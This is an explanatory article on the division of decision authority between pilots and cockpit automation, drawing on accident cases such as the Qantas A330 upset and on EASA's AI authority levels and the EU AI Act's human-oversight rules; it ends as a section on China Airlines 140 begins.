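# Authority Between Pilot and Automation: Override, Automatic Takeover and Partial Authority in the Cockpit

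## What authority means in a cockpit

In cockpit design, authority is the ability to decide and act without the other party's approval. The parties are the pilots and the automated functions that can control all or part of the aircraft, such as autopilots, flight control computers and systems that steer away from terrain. Designers decide in advance what each function may do alone, and what a pilot can stop and how quickly. Regulators check those choices before the aircraft enters service, and accident investigators review them when something goes wrong.

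On 7 October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when one of its three air data units began sending false readings. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) described what followed in *In-flight upset* (2011). Some of the false readings were spikes in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The flight recorder captured values of 50.6 degrees when the true figure was about 2. Two minutes after the false readings began, the flight control computers reacted to the spikes by pitching the nose down. The captain pulled back on the sidestick, the pilot's hand controller, within about a second, but the aircraft did not respond for roughly two seconds. It then responded, and the captain brought it back to its altitude after a loss of 690 feet. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured; the manoeuvre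 had thrown almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling.

Who prevailed depends on the part of the flight. The computers prevailed for two seconds, and again for at least two seconds when the nose dropped a second time, less than three minutes later. The captain prevailed for the rest of the flight, which lasted about fifty minutes until the landing.

### The captain's authority in law

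The written rules clearly give authority to the pilot in command, the pilot whom the operator puts in charge of the flight. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets common standards for flying, gives that pilot "final authority as to the disposition of the aircraft" in its *Rules of the Air* (2024). The same rules make the pilot in command responsible for operating the aircraft lawfully "whether manipulating the controls or not", and allow a departure from the rules when absolutely necessary for safety.

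American law is similar. Section 91.3 of the federal aviation rules (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*) makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and the final authority over it. In an emergency that calls for immediate action, the pilot may break any rule in Part 91 as far as the emergency requires, but must explain the deviation in writing if the regulator asks.

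These provisions settle disputes between people. A rule for airlines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), for example, gives the captain full control and authority "without limitation, over other crewmembers and their duties". A captain can order a first officer to let go of the controls, but can't give a flight control computer the same order. The captain can control the computer only through the switches, stick forces and software paths that the manufacturer built, and section 91.3 does not mention these.

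### Autopilots and fly-by-wire

An autopilot steers towards targets that the crew enters, such as an altitude or a rate of descent, and holds them until the crew changes the target or the autopilot disconnects. It follows the entry even if the crew meant something else. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, gives the example of an Airbus A320 that hit mountainous terrain near Strasbourg in 1992. The pilot wanted to descend along a path 3.3 degrees below the horizontal but had not pressed the button to select the right mode, so the autopilot treated the entry as 3,300 feet per minute, a far steeper descent. The crew kept their authority over the autopilot throughout but did not notice the error until the end.

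Fly-by-wire works one layer further down, between the pilots' controls and the control surfaces. In a conventional aircraft, mechanical parts carry the pilot's movements to the hydraulic actuators that drive the surfaces. In the A330, the ATSB explains, most of the pilots' controls have no direct mechanical link to the surfaces. Computers turn sidestick movements into electrical commands, then sense and correct the surfaces' movement. One of the five computers, the master, works out the orders for the others. In normal operation, the system also moves the surfaces on its own to keep the aircraft within a safe range of speed, attitude and load.

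Disconnecting the autopilot therefore leaves the fly-by-wire computers running. On the Qantas flight, the first autopilot disconnected by itself when the false data began. The crew engaged the second, and the captain disconnected it after 15 seconds because the procedure for unreliable airspeed required it. The nose went down about a minute later. The captain was flying by hand in the ordinary sense, but every input he made still passed through software before it reached the elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch the nose up and down.

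### Three senses of one word

Engineers and pilots use "authority" to mean at least three things. *Decision authority* is the ability to decide and act without the other party's approval. Here, "authority" on its own means decision authority. *Change authority* is the right to change who is in control, for instance by engaging, disconnecting or taking over from a function. *Actuator authority* is how far and how fast a function can physically move a control surface, whoever made the decision.

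The Qantas flight control computers could act without anyone's consent, and they had enough control over the elevators to drive them 10.3 degrees nose-down out of an available 15. The captain had adequate change authority over the autopilot but little over the flight control computers. A hand wheel for the pitch trim was always available, but it moves the horizontal stabiliser, the larger tail surface that changes pitch more slowly and for longer, and it could hardly have helped within two seconds.

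A single function can have a great deal of one kind of authority and very little of another. Auto-GCAS, the automatic ground collision avoidance system on combat aircraft, warns the pilot when it predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground. If the pilot does not react, it takes control and flies the recovery itself. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, keeps a record of what the developers learned from testing about letting pilots interfere. Mark Skoog, who took part in the tests, recalled that an override lasting 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet more altitude, and that even a slight input in the wrong direction could take it below its altitude floor. The developers responded by locking the pilot out in roll and yaw during the recovery. The pilot can add to the manoeuvre in pitch, up to the limits on angle of attack, and can end the recovery at any moment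 with a paddle switch at the base of the stick or a push of 19 pounds. Auto-GCAS can therefore start a recovery on its own and has sole control of roll and yaw during it, but it cannot keep control if the pilot wants it back.

Change authority is of little use to a pilot who does not exercise it. Inagaki describes an Airbus A300-600R on final approach to Nagoya in 1994. The pilot had accidentally triggered the go-around mode, which commands the aircraft to abandon the landing and climb. The pilot knew the mode was active but decided to land without following the procedure to cancel it. The pilot then pushed the nose down with the elevator while the autopilot raised it with the stabiliser. The autopilot's control loop treated the pilot's force as a disturbance, so the harder the pilot pushed, the more strongly the autopilot corrected. The aircraft stalled and crashed. The pilot and the autopilot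 each had actuator authority over a different surface, but the pilot had the right to end the conflict throughout.

### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

A useful standard for judging an arrangement like this comes from research on automated cars. Flemisch and colleagues proposed in 2012 that designers should distinguish four properties of each party.

*Ability* is having the skill and the means, including time and other resources, to perceive a situation, choose an adequate action and carry it out. *Authority* is what a party is allowed to do, and a designer normally grants it beforehand. Flemisch and colleagues split it into control authority, which is permission to exercise a given share of control, and the authority to change that share. *Control* is influencing the situation, usually through a repeating loop of perceiving, choosing and acting. *Responsibility* is assigned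 in advance, to motivate the right behaviour, and judged afterwards, when a party has to answer for the result.

The rule that connects them applies to each portion of control separately:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

It is unfair to hold people responsible for something they had no permission to influence, and dangerous to give them permission to do something they cannot do. A Boeing 747 flight near San Francisco in 1985 shows the danger. One engine had lost power at 41,000 feet, and the autopilot was holding the aircraft straight by lowering the left wing. The crew were watching the falling airspeed and, according to Inagaki, nothing showed them how much control input the autopilot was applying. The captain had full authority to take over and disconnected the autopilot, but was not able to fly the aircraft in that condition from the moment of taking over. The aircraft rolled to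 the right and dived, and the captain regained control only at 9,500 feet.

A pilot who is responsible for a function that acts faster than a person can may have more responsibility than authority or ability. The Qantas captain was in this position for the two seconds after 04:42:27. ICAO's rule made him responsible for the operation of the aircraft whether or not he was handling the controls, but he had no effective authority in that time because pulling on the sidestick changed nothing. He also had little ability to intervene. The crew had received a stream of caution messages, none of which pointed to a problem with the flight controls, and the elevators reached their furthest nose-down position in the same second that the captain began to pull.

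A designer who finds such a mismatch during design can give the pilot more ability, with an earlier warning or a slower function, or more authority, with a cancel switch that works at once. Either change can make the function less effective. Auto-GCAS has to act late and fast to be useful, and its developers found that partial interference by the pilot made the protection worse. The remaining option is to make the function's developers responsible for those seconds. Flemisch and colleagues describe a common division of responsibility in which developers answer for the system's correct behaviour within accepted standards and operators answer for its correct use.

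The investigators of the Qantas accident in effect did the same. The ATSB called the crew's responses timely and appropriate, and attributed the accident to a limitation in the flight control software combined with a failure in the data unit. Airbus then redesigned the way the software processes angle of attack. The captain's legal responsibility was still real. Over minutes, though not over seconds, it matched what the captain was able and free to do, which was to distrust the displays, fly without autopilot or automatic thrust, divert to Learmonth and descend cautiously in case the nose dropped again. A captain can properly be held responsible for a flight without being held responsible for two seconds of elevator movement. The law covers the operation of the aircraft as a whole and doesn't make that distinction.

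The match is easier to achieve where a machine only recommends, because a person can refuse the recommendation before it affects an aircraft. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, gives an example from air traffic control and lists the controllers' abilities, authority and responsibility under separate headings. The controllers must step in when a situation in their sector could lead to an incident. They may immediately ignore or override any AI recommendation there, and may disable a system that malfunctions.

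Flemisch and colleagues also let designers knowingly break the rule. In one of their examples, a car's automation takes over in an emergency because the driver would react too late. The driver keeps the right to override it but has almost no ability to do so. They accepted this inconsistency because the law at the time required that a driver could always override the automation. Whether a person should always have the final say in an aircraft has long been disputed.

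### Four functions, and the trouble with a single scale

An automated system may do some parts of a job and leave others to the pilot. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives designers a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It distinguishes four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and carrying out the action. Each can be automated to a different degree.

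TCAS, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system on airliners, shows why the split is useful. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, uses their range and altitude to check whether any is a threat, and selects a climb or descent, which it coordinates with the other aircraft if that one also has TCAS. It then issues an advisory, about 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, and the pilot flies the manoeuvre. TCAS therefore performs the decision function, one of the four, but it has no decision authority because nothing happens unless the pilot acts. EGPWS, which compares the aircraft's path with a terrain database, likewise warns of a collision with the ground and leaves the escape manoeuvre to the crew.

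| System | Acquires and analyses information | Selects an action | Carries it out | What the pilot can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGPWS | Yes | Issues alerts | No | Choose and fly the response |
| TCAS | Yes | Yes, climb or descend | No | Follow or disregard the advisory |
| Auto-GCAS | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the pilot does not react | Cancel at any time by switch or by force |
| A330 flight control computers, Qantas flight | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pull back, without effect for about two seconds |

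Pilots can disregard TCAS, but this freedom is of limited use because the advisories come in matched pairs. A pilot who does the opposite of one may fly straight into the aircraft that is following the other. In July 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over southern Germany after one crew descended as their system advised and the other descended despite being told to climb. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) treats this kind of pressure to comply as a separate concern from override. It calls for people to be able to overrule the automation and for the automation's outputs not to unduly sway their judgment, and a design can meet the first requirement without meeting the second.

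Older descriptions of automation use a single scale. The best known, by Sheridan and Verplank, has ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the person. At one level the computer acts only if the person approves, and at the next the person has a limited time to veto. Above that, the levels mostly rank how much the person learns about an action the computer has already taken. The scale doesn't cover whether the person can stop an action once it has begun, except at the very top, where the person can't. Auto-GCAS would sit near the veto level because it warns first and waits, but that placement leaves out the paddle switch, which matters only after the recovery has started. Two functions that act first and report afterwards would share a level even if a pilot could cancel only one of them.

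Flemisch and colleagues' diagrams separate how much control each party has from who may change that share. A position on a line from fully manual to fully automatic marks each party's share, and arrows mark who may move that position and in which direction. In ordinary driving, their example car could only propose that the automation take a larger share, and the driver decided. In an emergency, the car could take that share itself. The phrase "more automation" describes a movement along the line but not who may make it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also relies on who may change the shares when it defines partial authority. It uses the term for the human's share when an AI takes some decisions by itself and the human can still intervene.

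## How European regulators define full, partial and limited authority

EASA published its definitions of authority in March 2024, in Issue 02 of a concept paper called *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. A concept paper is early guidance on the evidence the agency is likely to demand from manufacturers. It isn't law, but according to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), the agency was already applying the first issue and a draft of the second to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for designs that the standard rules do not cover.

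The scheme covers only systems with at least one machine learning model, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. So the flight control computers on the Qantas A330 would have no level under the scheme, even though they could move the elevators without the captain's consent.

EASA uses "authority" to mean decision authority, which either the AI-based system or the end user, the person who works with it, can hold. EASA built its scale from the four functions of Parasuraman and colleagues and the HARVIS research project's distinction between automation that supports a person in a function and automation that performs the function itself. It then divided the automatic cases by the person's oversight, which can be directed, supervised, safeguarded or absent.

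### The six levels

EASA's table always describes the human's authority. Comparing each definition with the previous one shows what the human gives up.

| Level | What the AI does | Oversight | Human's authority | What the human gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Helps to acquire and analyse information | No special term | Full | Nothing |
| 1B, assistance | Helps the human to decide | No special term | Full | Nothing |
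| 2A, cooperation | Carries out directed decisions automatically | Directed | Full | Carrying out every action in person |
| 2B, collaboration | Decides and acts automatically | Supervised | Partial | Checking every decision |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts automatically | Safeguarded | Limited, upon alerting | Intervening in every action, and overriding without an alert |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts automatically | None | Not applicable | Overriding at all |

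EASA's example of Level 1B is a tool that listens to air traffic control, recognises a radio frequency and suggests it to the pilot, who checks it before tuning the radio. FOR-DEC AI, a newer product that helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty, seems to fit the same level. EASA chose it as a finalist in a competition in September 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* quotes a description of the product by its developer, Kairós Aeroespacial: "The pilot remains the decision-maker."

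At Level 2A the system also acts. For example, an assistant might configure the aircraft for the approach after the pilot decides to begin it. Directed oversight means that the pilot can monitor the system's tasks, cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. The line between 1B and 2A is less clear than in the table, because EASA also allows some automatic action at Level 1. The radio tool stays at Level 1B even if it sends the frequency straight to the avionics after the pilot accepts it, while the approach assistant, which also waits for the pilot's decision, is at Level 2A.

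Under supervised oversight, at Level 2B, the pilot no longer cross-checks every decision. The system makes some decisions and carries out some actions "in a relative independence", but the pilot can still intervene in every action. EASA also expects the pilot and the system to maintain shared situational awareness.

Level 3A removes much more of the human's authority, allowing them to override only selected decisions and actions, and only upon an alert and when safety or security makes it necessary. EASA gives the example of an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert. It also appears to count a pilot in the cockpit as a possible Level 3A user, so even a pilot on board may have only limited authority.

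If the right to intervene begins only with an alert, it depends on the quality of that alert. None of the Qantas crew's caution messages indicated a problem with the flight controls, so under a strict Level 3A arrangement the captain might have had no right to intervene until the aircraft was already diving. At Level 3B there is no end user to alert.

### Giving up approval but keeping intervention

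The step from full to partial authority is smaller than it sounds. At Level 2B, the pilot no longer approves every decision in advance but can still override the resulting actions. Similarly, a first officer might choose when to extend the flaps without asking the captain, who can countermand the choice but has to notice it in time.

None of EASA's four definitions of oversight includes a time limit for intervention. A pilot whose override works at once and one whose override takes two seconds could both count as able to intervene, unless someone checks whether two seconds is soon enough. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, makes the more general point that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal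 operations. The levels do not measure whether the pilot is able to perform that role.

EASA's wording also leaves some doubt about whether the user must be able to intervene in decisions at Level 2B, or only in actions. Its definition of supervised oversight mentions intervention in every *action*, but its explanation of the boundary with Level 3A makes the user's ability to intervene in every "decision-making and/or action implementation" a strong prerequisite for Level 2. If the "and" applies, the user must be able to intervene in every decision at Level 2B, which removes much of the difference from Level 2A. If the "or" applies, being able to stop the actions is enough. EASA's overview of the levels supports the "or" reading, since it describes full oversight and an ability to override the system's actions at any time but doesn't mention decisions.

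The difference matters when a decision produces no action. If a virtual co-pilot judges a fault to be minor and does not mention it, the pilot has nothing to interrupt and may never learn that a decision was made. A pilot with directed oversight could have cross-checked the decision, but on the weaker reading, which fits more of the text, a pilot with partial authority does not have that protection.

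EASA's examples are inconsistent on whether full authority requires the pilot's approval or only a chance to check. One example of Level 2A is a system that continues an automatic landing at decision height, the height at which a crew must either have the runway in view or abandon the landing. The pilot can override the system and go around, but the system doesn't need approval to continue. EASA still describes the pilot's authority at this level as full.

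The same document applies a stricter test to an experimental auto-taxi system from Boeing. The system receives its clearance by radio from ground control, reads it back, plans a route and drives the aircraft along it. The crew confirms the route before the aircraft moves, and can override or disconnect the system at any time. The readback is the only step the system takes without separate approval. The use case treats this step as authority that has passed to the machine, leaving the crew with partial authority. The automatic landing would also give the pilot partial authority under this test. The readback might qualify as Level 2A under the looser test, because the crew listens to the exchange and can correct it.

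Boeing's system is still classified as Level 2A. Under the reasoning in the taxi use case, a system belongs to the level it most closely resembles, and one or a few features of a higher level should not move it up. Under EASA's general guidance, however, a system belongs to the highest level it meets, and the applicant should assume the higher level when in doubt. The general guidance deserves more weight because it applies to every applicant, while the use case illustrates a research project that was still under way. The level helps determine which of EASA's objectives developers must meet.

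Level 2B is also difficult to apply because it combines partial authority with teamwork. EASA expects a Level 2B system to share a goal with the pilot, communicate and adjust the division of tasks in real time. A machine learning version of Auto-GCAS would do none of this, but it would start a recovery without approval and let the pilot cancel it. It would match Level 2B in authority and Level 2A in its fixed, predefined role. The rule for doubtful cases would probably put it at Level 2B, but many of the expectations about conversation and shared goals would barely apply to a system that acts in the last seconds before impact.

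### Why the level stays the same in flight

An EASA AI level reflects the most that a system can do. A Level 2B system might only monitor the aircraft during the cruise and take several decisions by itself during the approach, but it remains Level 2B throughout. EASA contrasts its scheme with ordinary scales of automation, on which a system can move between levels as the phase of flight changes or equipment fails.

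Developers need to know the level before they build the system because it helps determine the evidence they must produce. A system that can decide alone for five minutes needs evidence for those five minutes, even if it only gives advice for the rest of the flight. Pilots cannot tell from the level who has a particular task at a particular moment, so the displays and procedures have to supply that information.

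EASA distinguishes between the *allocation scheme*, which is the whole set of tasks that the human or the system may ever have, and the *allocation pattern*, which is how those tasks are divided at a given time. In EASA's example, a system that manages altitude controls only speed in the cruise but may also control the flaps, ailerons, thrust and attitude in the initial climb. The pattern changes between these phases, but the scheme stays the same. Designers set the patterns in advance at Level 2A, whereas at Level 2B the pattern can change in real time within a scheme that is still fixed.

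This gives a Level 2B system some change authority as well as some decision authority. Flemisch and colleagues would draw it as an extra arrow showing that the machine can change how control is divided. EASA's table has no column for change authority, and its level definitions don't specify whether the system needs permission before it takes a task or hands one back. Two systems could therefore differ on this point and both be classed as Level 2B.

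EASA also forbids assigning the same task to both the pilot and the system at once. In its example of a shared descent, the system manages speed with the throttles and airbrakes, and the pilot manages attitude and trim. The pilot "does not interfere" with the throttles. This presumably describes normal teamwork, since losing the right to intervene would contradict the definition of Level 2. Separate tasks can still conflict, because when the pilot lowers the nose, the aircraft accelerates, which changes the speed the system is managing.

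The level also depends on how broadly the applicant describes a task. EASA tells applicants to classify the high-level tasks at which the human and the system interact, not the system's smaller functions. Otherwise, the steering corrections that keep a taxiing aircraft on its line might count as non-supervised decisions, since no pilot approves or reviews each one. But the rule leaves applicants some room to place a significant decision inside a larger task that looks well supervised.

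### Proxima, task by task

EASA had no compelling real example of a Level 2 system outside research, so a task force of its Scientific Committee devised a hypothetical one, Proxima, a virtual co-pilot for large transport aircraft flown by a single pilot. Proxima converses in ordinary language, follows what the pilot does and sees, and uses cameras and other sensors to estimate the pilot's workload and physical state.

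In the scenario, an aircraft from Paris is descending towards Frankfurt at about 10,000 feet when its automatic flight control system fails. The autopilot disconnects and the pilot decides to continue the approach by hand. Proxima monitors the aircraft and the pilot, and takes part in flying, navigating, communicating and managing the aircraft's systems.

EASA classifies the whole of Proxima as Level 2B. Its definitions give a more varied result when applied to one task at a time.

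| Task | Proxima's part | What the pilot can still do | Level of the task alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering by hand | Watches for deviations | Everything | 1A for the monitoring; the steering itself has no level |
| Configuring the aircraft, including the landing gear | Makes the settings automatically | Countermand or reverse them | 2A if the pilot orders them, 2B if Proxima chooses when |
| Navigating | Enters data in the flight management system | Correct the entry, or not follow it | 2B if Proxima chooses the entry |
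| Communicating | Speaks to controllers | Correct a message, but not recall it | 2B if Proxima speaks without approval |
| Handling failures | Identifies and manages the failure | Stop any step that is not yet complete | 1A for identifying, up to 2B for managing |
| Adjusting support | Estimates the pilot's workload and takes on more or less work | Override the new division | 2B |

The whole system is 2B under the rule that the highest level counts. EASA gives a similar justification, saying that Proxima shares goals and tasks with the pilot, makes decisions that the pilot can oversee and override, and adjusts the division of tasks as events change.

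The pilot's ability to intervene is more useful for some tasks than for others. In this scenario, a wrong navigation entry is the easiest to correct because, without an autopilot, the aircraft does not turn until the pilot follows the changed guidance. Landing gear that comes down too early adds drag at once, though the pilot can usually raise it again. A radio message cannot be withdrawn, and a controller may have moved other aircraft before the correction arrives. Some steps in a failure procedure, such as discharging a fire extinguisher, are also irreversible. For irreversible steps, a right to override the decision afterwards gives the pilot much less control than a right to approve it beforehand. A designer could require approval for these steps and still have a Level 2B system, since partial authority covers only some decisions.

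The hardest case to classify is a pilot who loses consciousness. EASA lists incapacitation among the conditions that Proxima can detect and adapt its support to. Supervised oversight requires a person who can monitor and intervene, and an unconscious pilot can do neither. If Proxima could complete the flight alone, it would seem to belong at Level 3 under the rule of highest capability, however rarely it used that ability. EASA's scenario doesn't raise this question because the pilot stays awake and lands the aircraft. The question is hard to avoid for a real system, since the second pilot in today's cockpits is there partly to take over from the first.

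EASA expects the pilot in command to keep much the same responsibilities as in an aircraft with two pilots, but acknowledges that Proxima partly reduces the pilot's authority for certain tasks. More generally, it states that the user remains accountable at Level 2 and that the accountability scheme does not change. This is hard to reconcile with the rule from Flemisch and colleagues that responsibility should not exceed authority. The pilot's ability to intervene has to compensate for the reduced authority. It can when the pilot notices and reverses a flap setting, but not when the system makes a decision without telling the pilot or one that cannot be reversed.

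The Proxima example is also unfinished. Its stated benefit, helping the pilot confirm a radio frequency when the audio is poor, appears word for word in the description of the Level 1B radio tool. Proxima shows how EASA intends the levels to work, but it is not evidence that such a co-pilot would work. EASA has also said that it will initially refuse machine learning components at the two highest assurance levels.

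### From guidance to rules

EASA began to turn this guidance into regulation on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft for public comment. EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking task, RMT.0742, make Issue 02 its basis. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the proposal points to future requirements for "AI-based assistance and AI-human teaming", EASA's names for Levels 1 and 2. The draft therefore extends to partial authority but not to the limited authority of Level 3A.

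The draft is also generic, with standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics that could apply anywhere in aviation. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to adapt them to each domain, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). On 10 September 2026, AVweb described this second proposal as still to come, and EASA's list of recent work for that month's conference included NPA 2025-07 but no successor. Comments on the first proposal had closed in March, but EASA had not yet published its responses. At that point there was no draft rule on how to apply partial authority to cockpit equipment.

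The concept paper is now ahead of the rules. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June and took comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to Level 3, where the human may be "either remotely present, or not present during the operation". It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stored knowledge. EASA still lists the document as a proposed issue on its download page.

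The scale now also has a Level 0, which EASA describes as AI that acquires and analyses information with no direct user and no link to decision-making. Under Issue 02, such a system would probably have counted as Level 1A. The change does not reduce anyone's authority, because a Level 0 system makes no decisions and advises nobody directly.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, describes the AI at Level 3 as having full authority to make and carry out decisions. EASA had already used almost the same words in Issue 02. The labels can easily mislead, because "full authority" belongs to the human at Level 2A but to the machine at Level 3. At Level 3A, the human's "limited authority" is only a conditional right to override a system that otherwise decides everything.

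The same post describes two new forms of oversight for Level 3. In *remote oversight*, a person at a distance intervenes only when the system raises an alert, which closely matches the safeguarded oversight of Issue 02. In *delegated oversight*, an independent "operational oversight system" replaces the human monitor, so one machine has the authority to stop another. This could be faster than any pilot, and it avoids the risk that a person loses concentration after hours of monitoring. The designers must then show that the second system detects the failures of the first and does not share them. Responsibility is less settled. EASA wrote in Issue 02 that the transfer of authority at Level 3 would need specific work on accountability, and in September 2026 it still listed who remains responsible under advanced automation as a question for authorities to ask.

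### How the AI Act reaches the cockpit

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, is a general law that sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee such a system while it is in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and interrupt it.

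Article 14 does not apply to aircraft directly. Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation, the law that gives EASA its powers. Under the amendment, when the European Commission adopts detailed aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems in Chapter III, Section 2, which include Article 14. EASA explained this mechanism in its roadmap, when the provision was still Article 81 of a draft, and listed airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft as the areas concerned. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response to that section of the Act. EASA also hopes to extend the framework to areas outside Article 108, such as aerodromes.

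Levels 1 and 2 fit Article 14 fairly easily, because a pilot who can intervene in every action can override and interrupt, at least when there is time to do so. The Act's emphasis on *effective* oversight could support a stricter test than EASA's definitions, which do not address how long an intervention takes or whether the pilot would notice that one is needed.

Level 3 is harder to reconcile with Article 14. Under remote oversight, a person can still act, but only after an alert. Delegated oversight, Level 3B, gives a machine the role that Article 14 assigns to a natural person. EASA designed both to satisfy the article, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*. The case for delegated oversight depends partly on how broadly the words "take into account" can be read. If they let aviation rules pursue the purpose of human oversight by other means, an independent monitor supported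 by strong evidence might be acceptable. If a person must be able to step in during the flight, Level 3B cannot comply, however reliable the monitor is.

The legal link is under revision. In November 2025 the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) set out amendments to the AI Act and the Basic Regulation to simplify how the AI rules take effect. On 13 May 2026, member states' representatives confirmed their agreement on a compromise text, according to a note from the Council of the European Union (2026).

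## How pilots take control back from automation

EASA's partial authority and Article 14 of the AI Act both rely on a person who can intervene in time. In flight, an intervention is a chain of five steps. The pilot has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose it well enough to choose a remedy, decide to step in, and act on the right control. The aircraft then has to respond. An override, which here means any human action that defeats what an automated function is doing or has decided, succeeds only if the whole chain ends before the situation becomes unrecoverable:

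notice + diagnose + decide + act + aircraft response < time available

Each term is measured in seconds. The time available runs from the moment the automation begins to do the wrong thing to the collision, stall or other event the pilot is trying to prevent.

### One override in seconds

Suppose an autopilot is holding an airliner level when TCAS tells the pilot to climb. The pilot has to override the autopilot, even though it has not failed, because level flight is now wrong. According to Inagaki, pilots should respond to such an advisory within 5 seconds, and the shortest warning comes about 15 seconds before the closest approach. The other figures below are assumptions to illustrate the calculation.

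| Step | Pilot disconnects the autopilot, then climbs | Pilot first pulls against the autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the advisory | 1 s | 1 s |
| Diagnose | 1 s | 1 s |
| Decide | 1 s | 1 s |
| Act | 2 s | 7 s |
| Aircraft climbs clear | 6 s | 6 s |
| Total | 11 s | 16 s |
| Margin out of 15 s | 4 s | −1 s |

In the right-hand column, the pilot pulls against an autopilot that stays engaged for five seconds before pressing the disconnect button. The other steps are the same, so this delay makes the override a second too late. An earlier alert would leave enough time. EGPWS, the terrain warning system, gives its most urgent warning 20 to 30 seconds before a possible collision and a milder caution at 40 to 60 seconds, so a 16-second sequence would finish in time.

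TCAS shortens the pilot's diagnosis because it selects the manoeuvre. Pilots usually have less help diagnosing a problem. Inagaki describes a 1994 test flight at Toulouse in which the crew of an Airbus A330 switched on the autopilot six seconds after take-off, then reduced the left engine to idle to simulate a failure. The autopilot had just changed to a mode for levelling off at 2,000 feet and had calculated the manoeuvre for a climb of 6,000 feet per minute. On one engine, the aircraft could climb at only 2,000 feet per minute. The autopilot kept raising the nose to reach the higher rate, and that mode had no limit on pitch.

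The pilots realised that something was wrong but couldn't work out what the autopilot was doing or why. The captain disconnected it when the nose was 31.6 degrees up, too late to regain control. While the crew were diagnosing the problem, the autopilot was reducing the time they had left. A slow diagnosis can therefore both increase the left side of the inequality and leave a worse situation to recover from.

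In other accidents, the problem arose at a different step in taking back control. The crew near Strasbourg never noticed how fast they were descending. The Qantas captain pulled back on his sidestick within about a second, but the aircraft did not respond immediately.

### The means of override

Pilots have several ways to stop an automated function, and they differ in what they leave running.

| Means | What it stops | What may remain |
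|---|---|---|
| Disconnect button | The autopilot's commands | The trim that the autopilot has already set, and any fly-by-wire computers |
| Force on the controls | The autopilot, if the force triggers a disconnect | An engaged autopilot that keeps opposing the pilot |
| Mode change | The autopilot's current goal | The autopilot, working towards a new goal |
| Cutting power | The whole function | The surface, wherever the function left it |
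| Sidestick takeover button | The other pilot's inputs, and the autopilot | The fly-by-wire computers |

Pressing the disconnect button is the most direct way for pilots to take control back from automation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), recommends that pilots be able to find the button without looking and press it without shifting their grip or moving the control wheel by accident. It also recommends that designers consider a pilot who is holding the wheel far to one side or pulling hard on it, and who may need the other hand to press the button.

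If the safety analysis calls for a backup way to disconnect the autopilot, the FAA accepts a switch or bar on the autopilot's control panel, or the trim switch on the control wheel. It does not accept circuit breakers, presumably because a pilot would have to find the right one in a hurry. Cutting power is an accepted way to stop some other automatic functions. The Boeing 737, for example, has cutout switches that remove electric power from the stabiliser trim, which crews could use to stop MCAS, an automatic nose-down trim function.

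The most natural way to take back control is by force, since a pilot who dislikes where the nose is going will tend to push or pull. The FAA uses "override" only for actions that oppose or alter what the autopilot is doing without first disengaging it. Many autopilots disconnect once the force is large enough. On some aircraft the threshold is 25 pounds at the control column, with higher values for approach, landing and go-around. If the threshold is low, a pilot can disconnect the autopilot by bumping the column while getting into the seat, but if it is high, the pilot and autopilot may work against each other for longer. Moving the elevator against the autopilot can take less force than disconnecting it, so a pilot can affect the aircraft's flight while the autopilot stays on.

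A mode change works only if the pilot knows the current mode and how to leave it. The FAA warns that a busy crew may miss a mode change shown by a label on the display. Pilots moving between aircraft types have also confused the go-around button with the one that disconnects automatic thrust.

Sidestick priority resolves conflicting inputs from the two pilots. On Airbus fly-by-wire aircraft, the two sticks do not move together, and if both pilots make inputs, the computers add them, up to the limit of a single stick. Either pilot can cancel the other's input by pressing and holding the takeover button on their own stick. Lights and a spoken message indicate who has priority. The button would not have helped the Qantas captain, because the same computers that did not respond to the pull on one stick also processed inputs from the other.

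### China Airlines 140

China Airlines 140 is the clearest case of a pilot opposing an autopilot without disconnecting it. The A300 was arriving from Taipei with 271 people on board when it crashed at Nagoya on 26 April 1994. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission used the flight recorders to reconstruct the last minutes of the flight in *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996).

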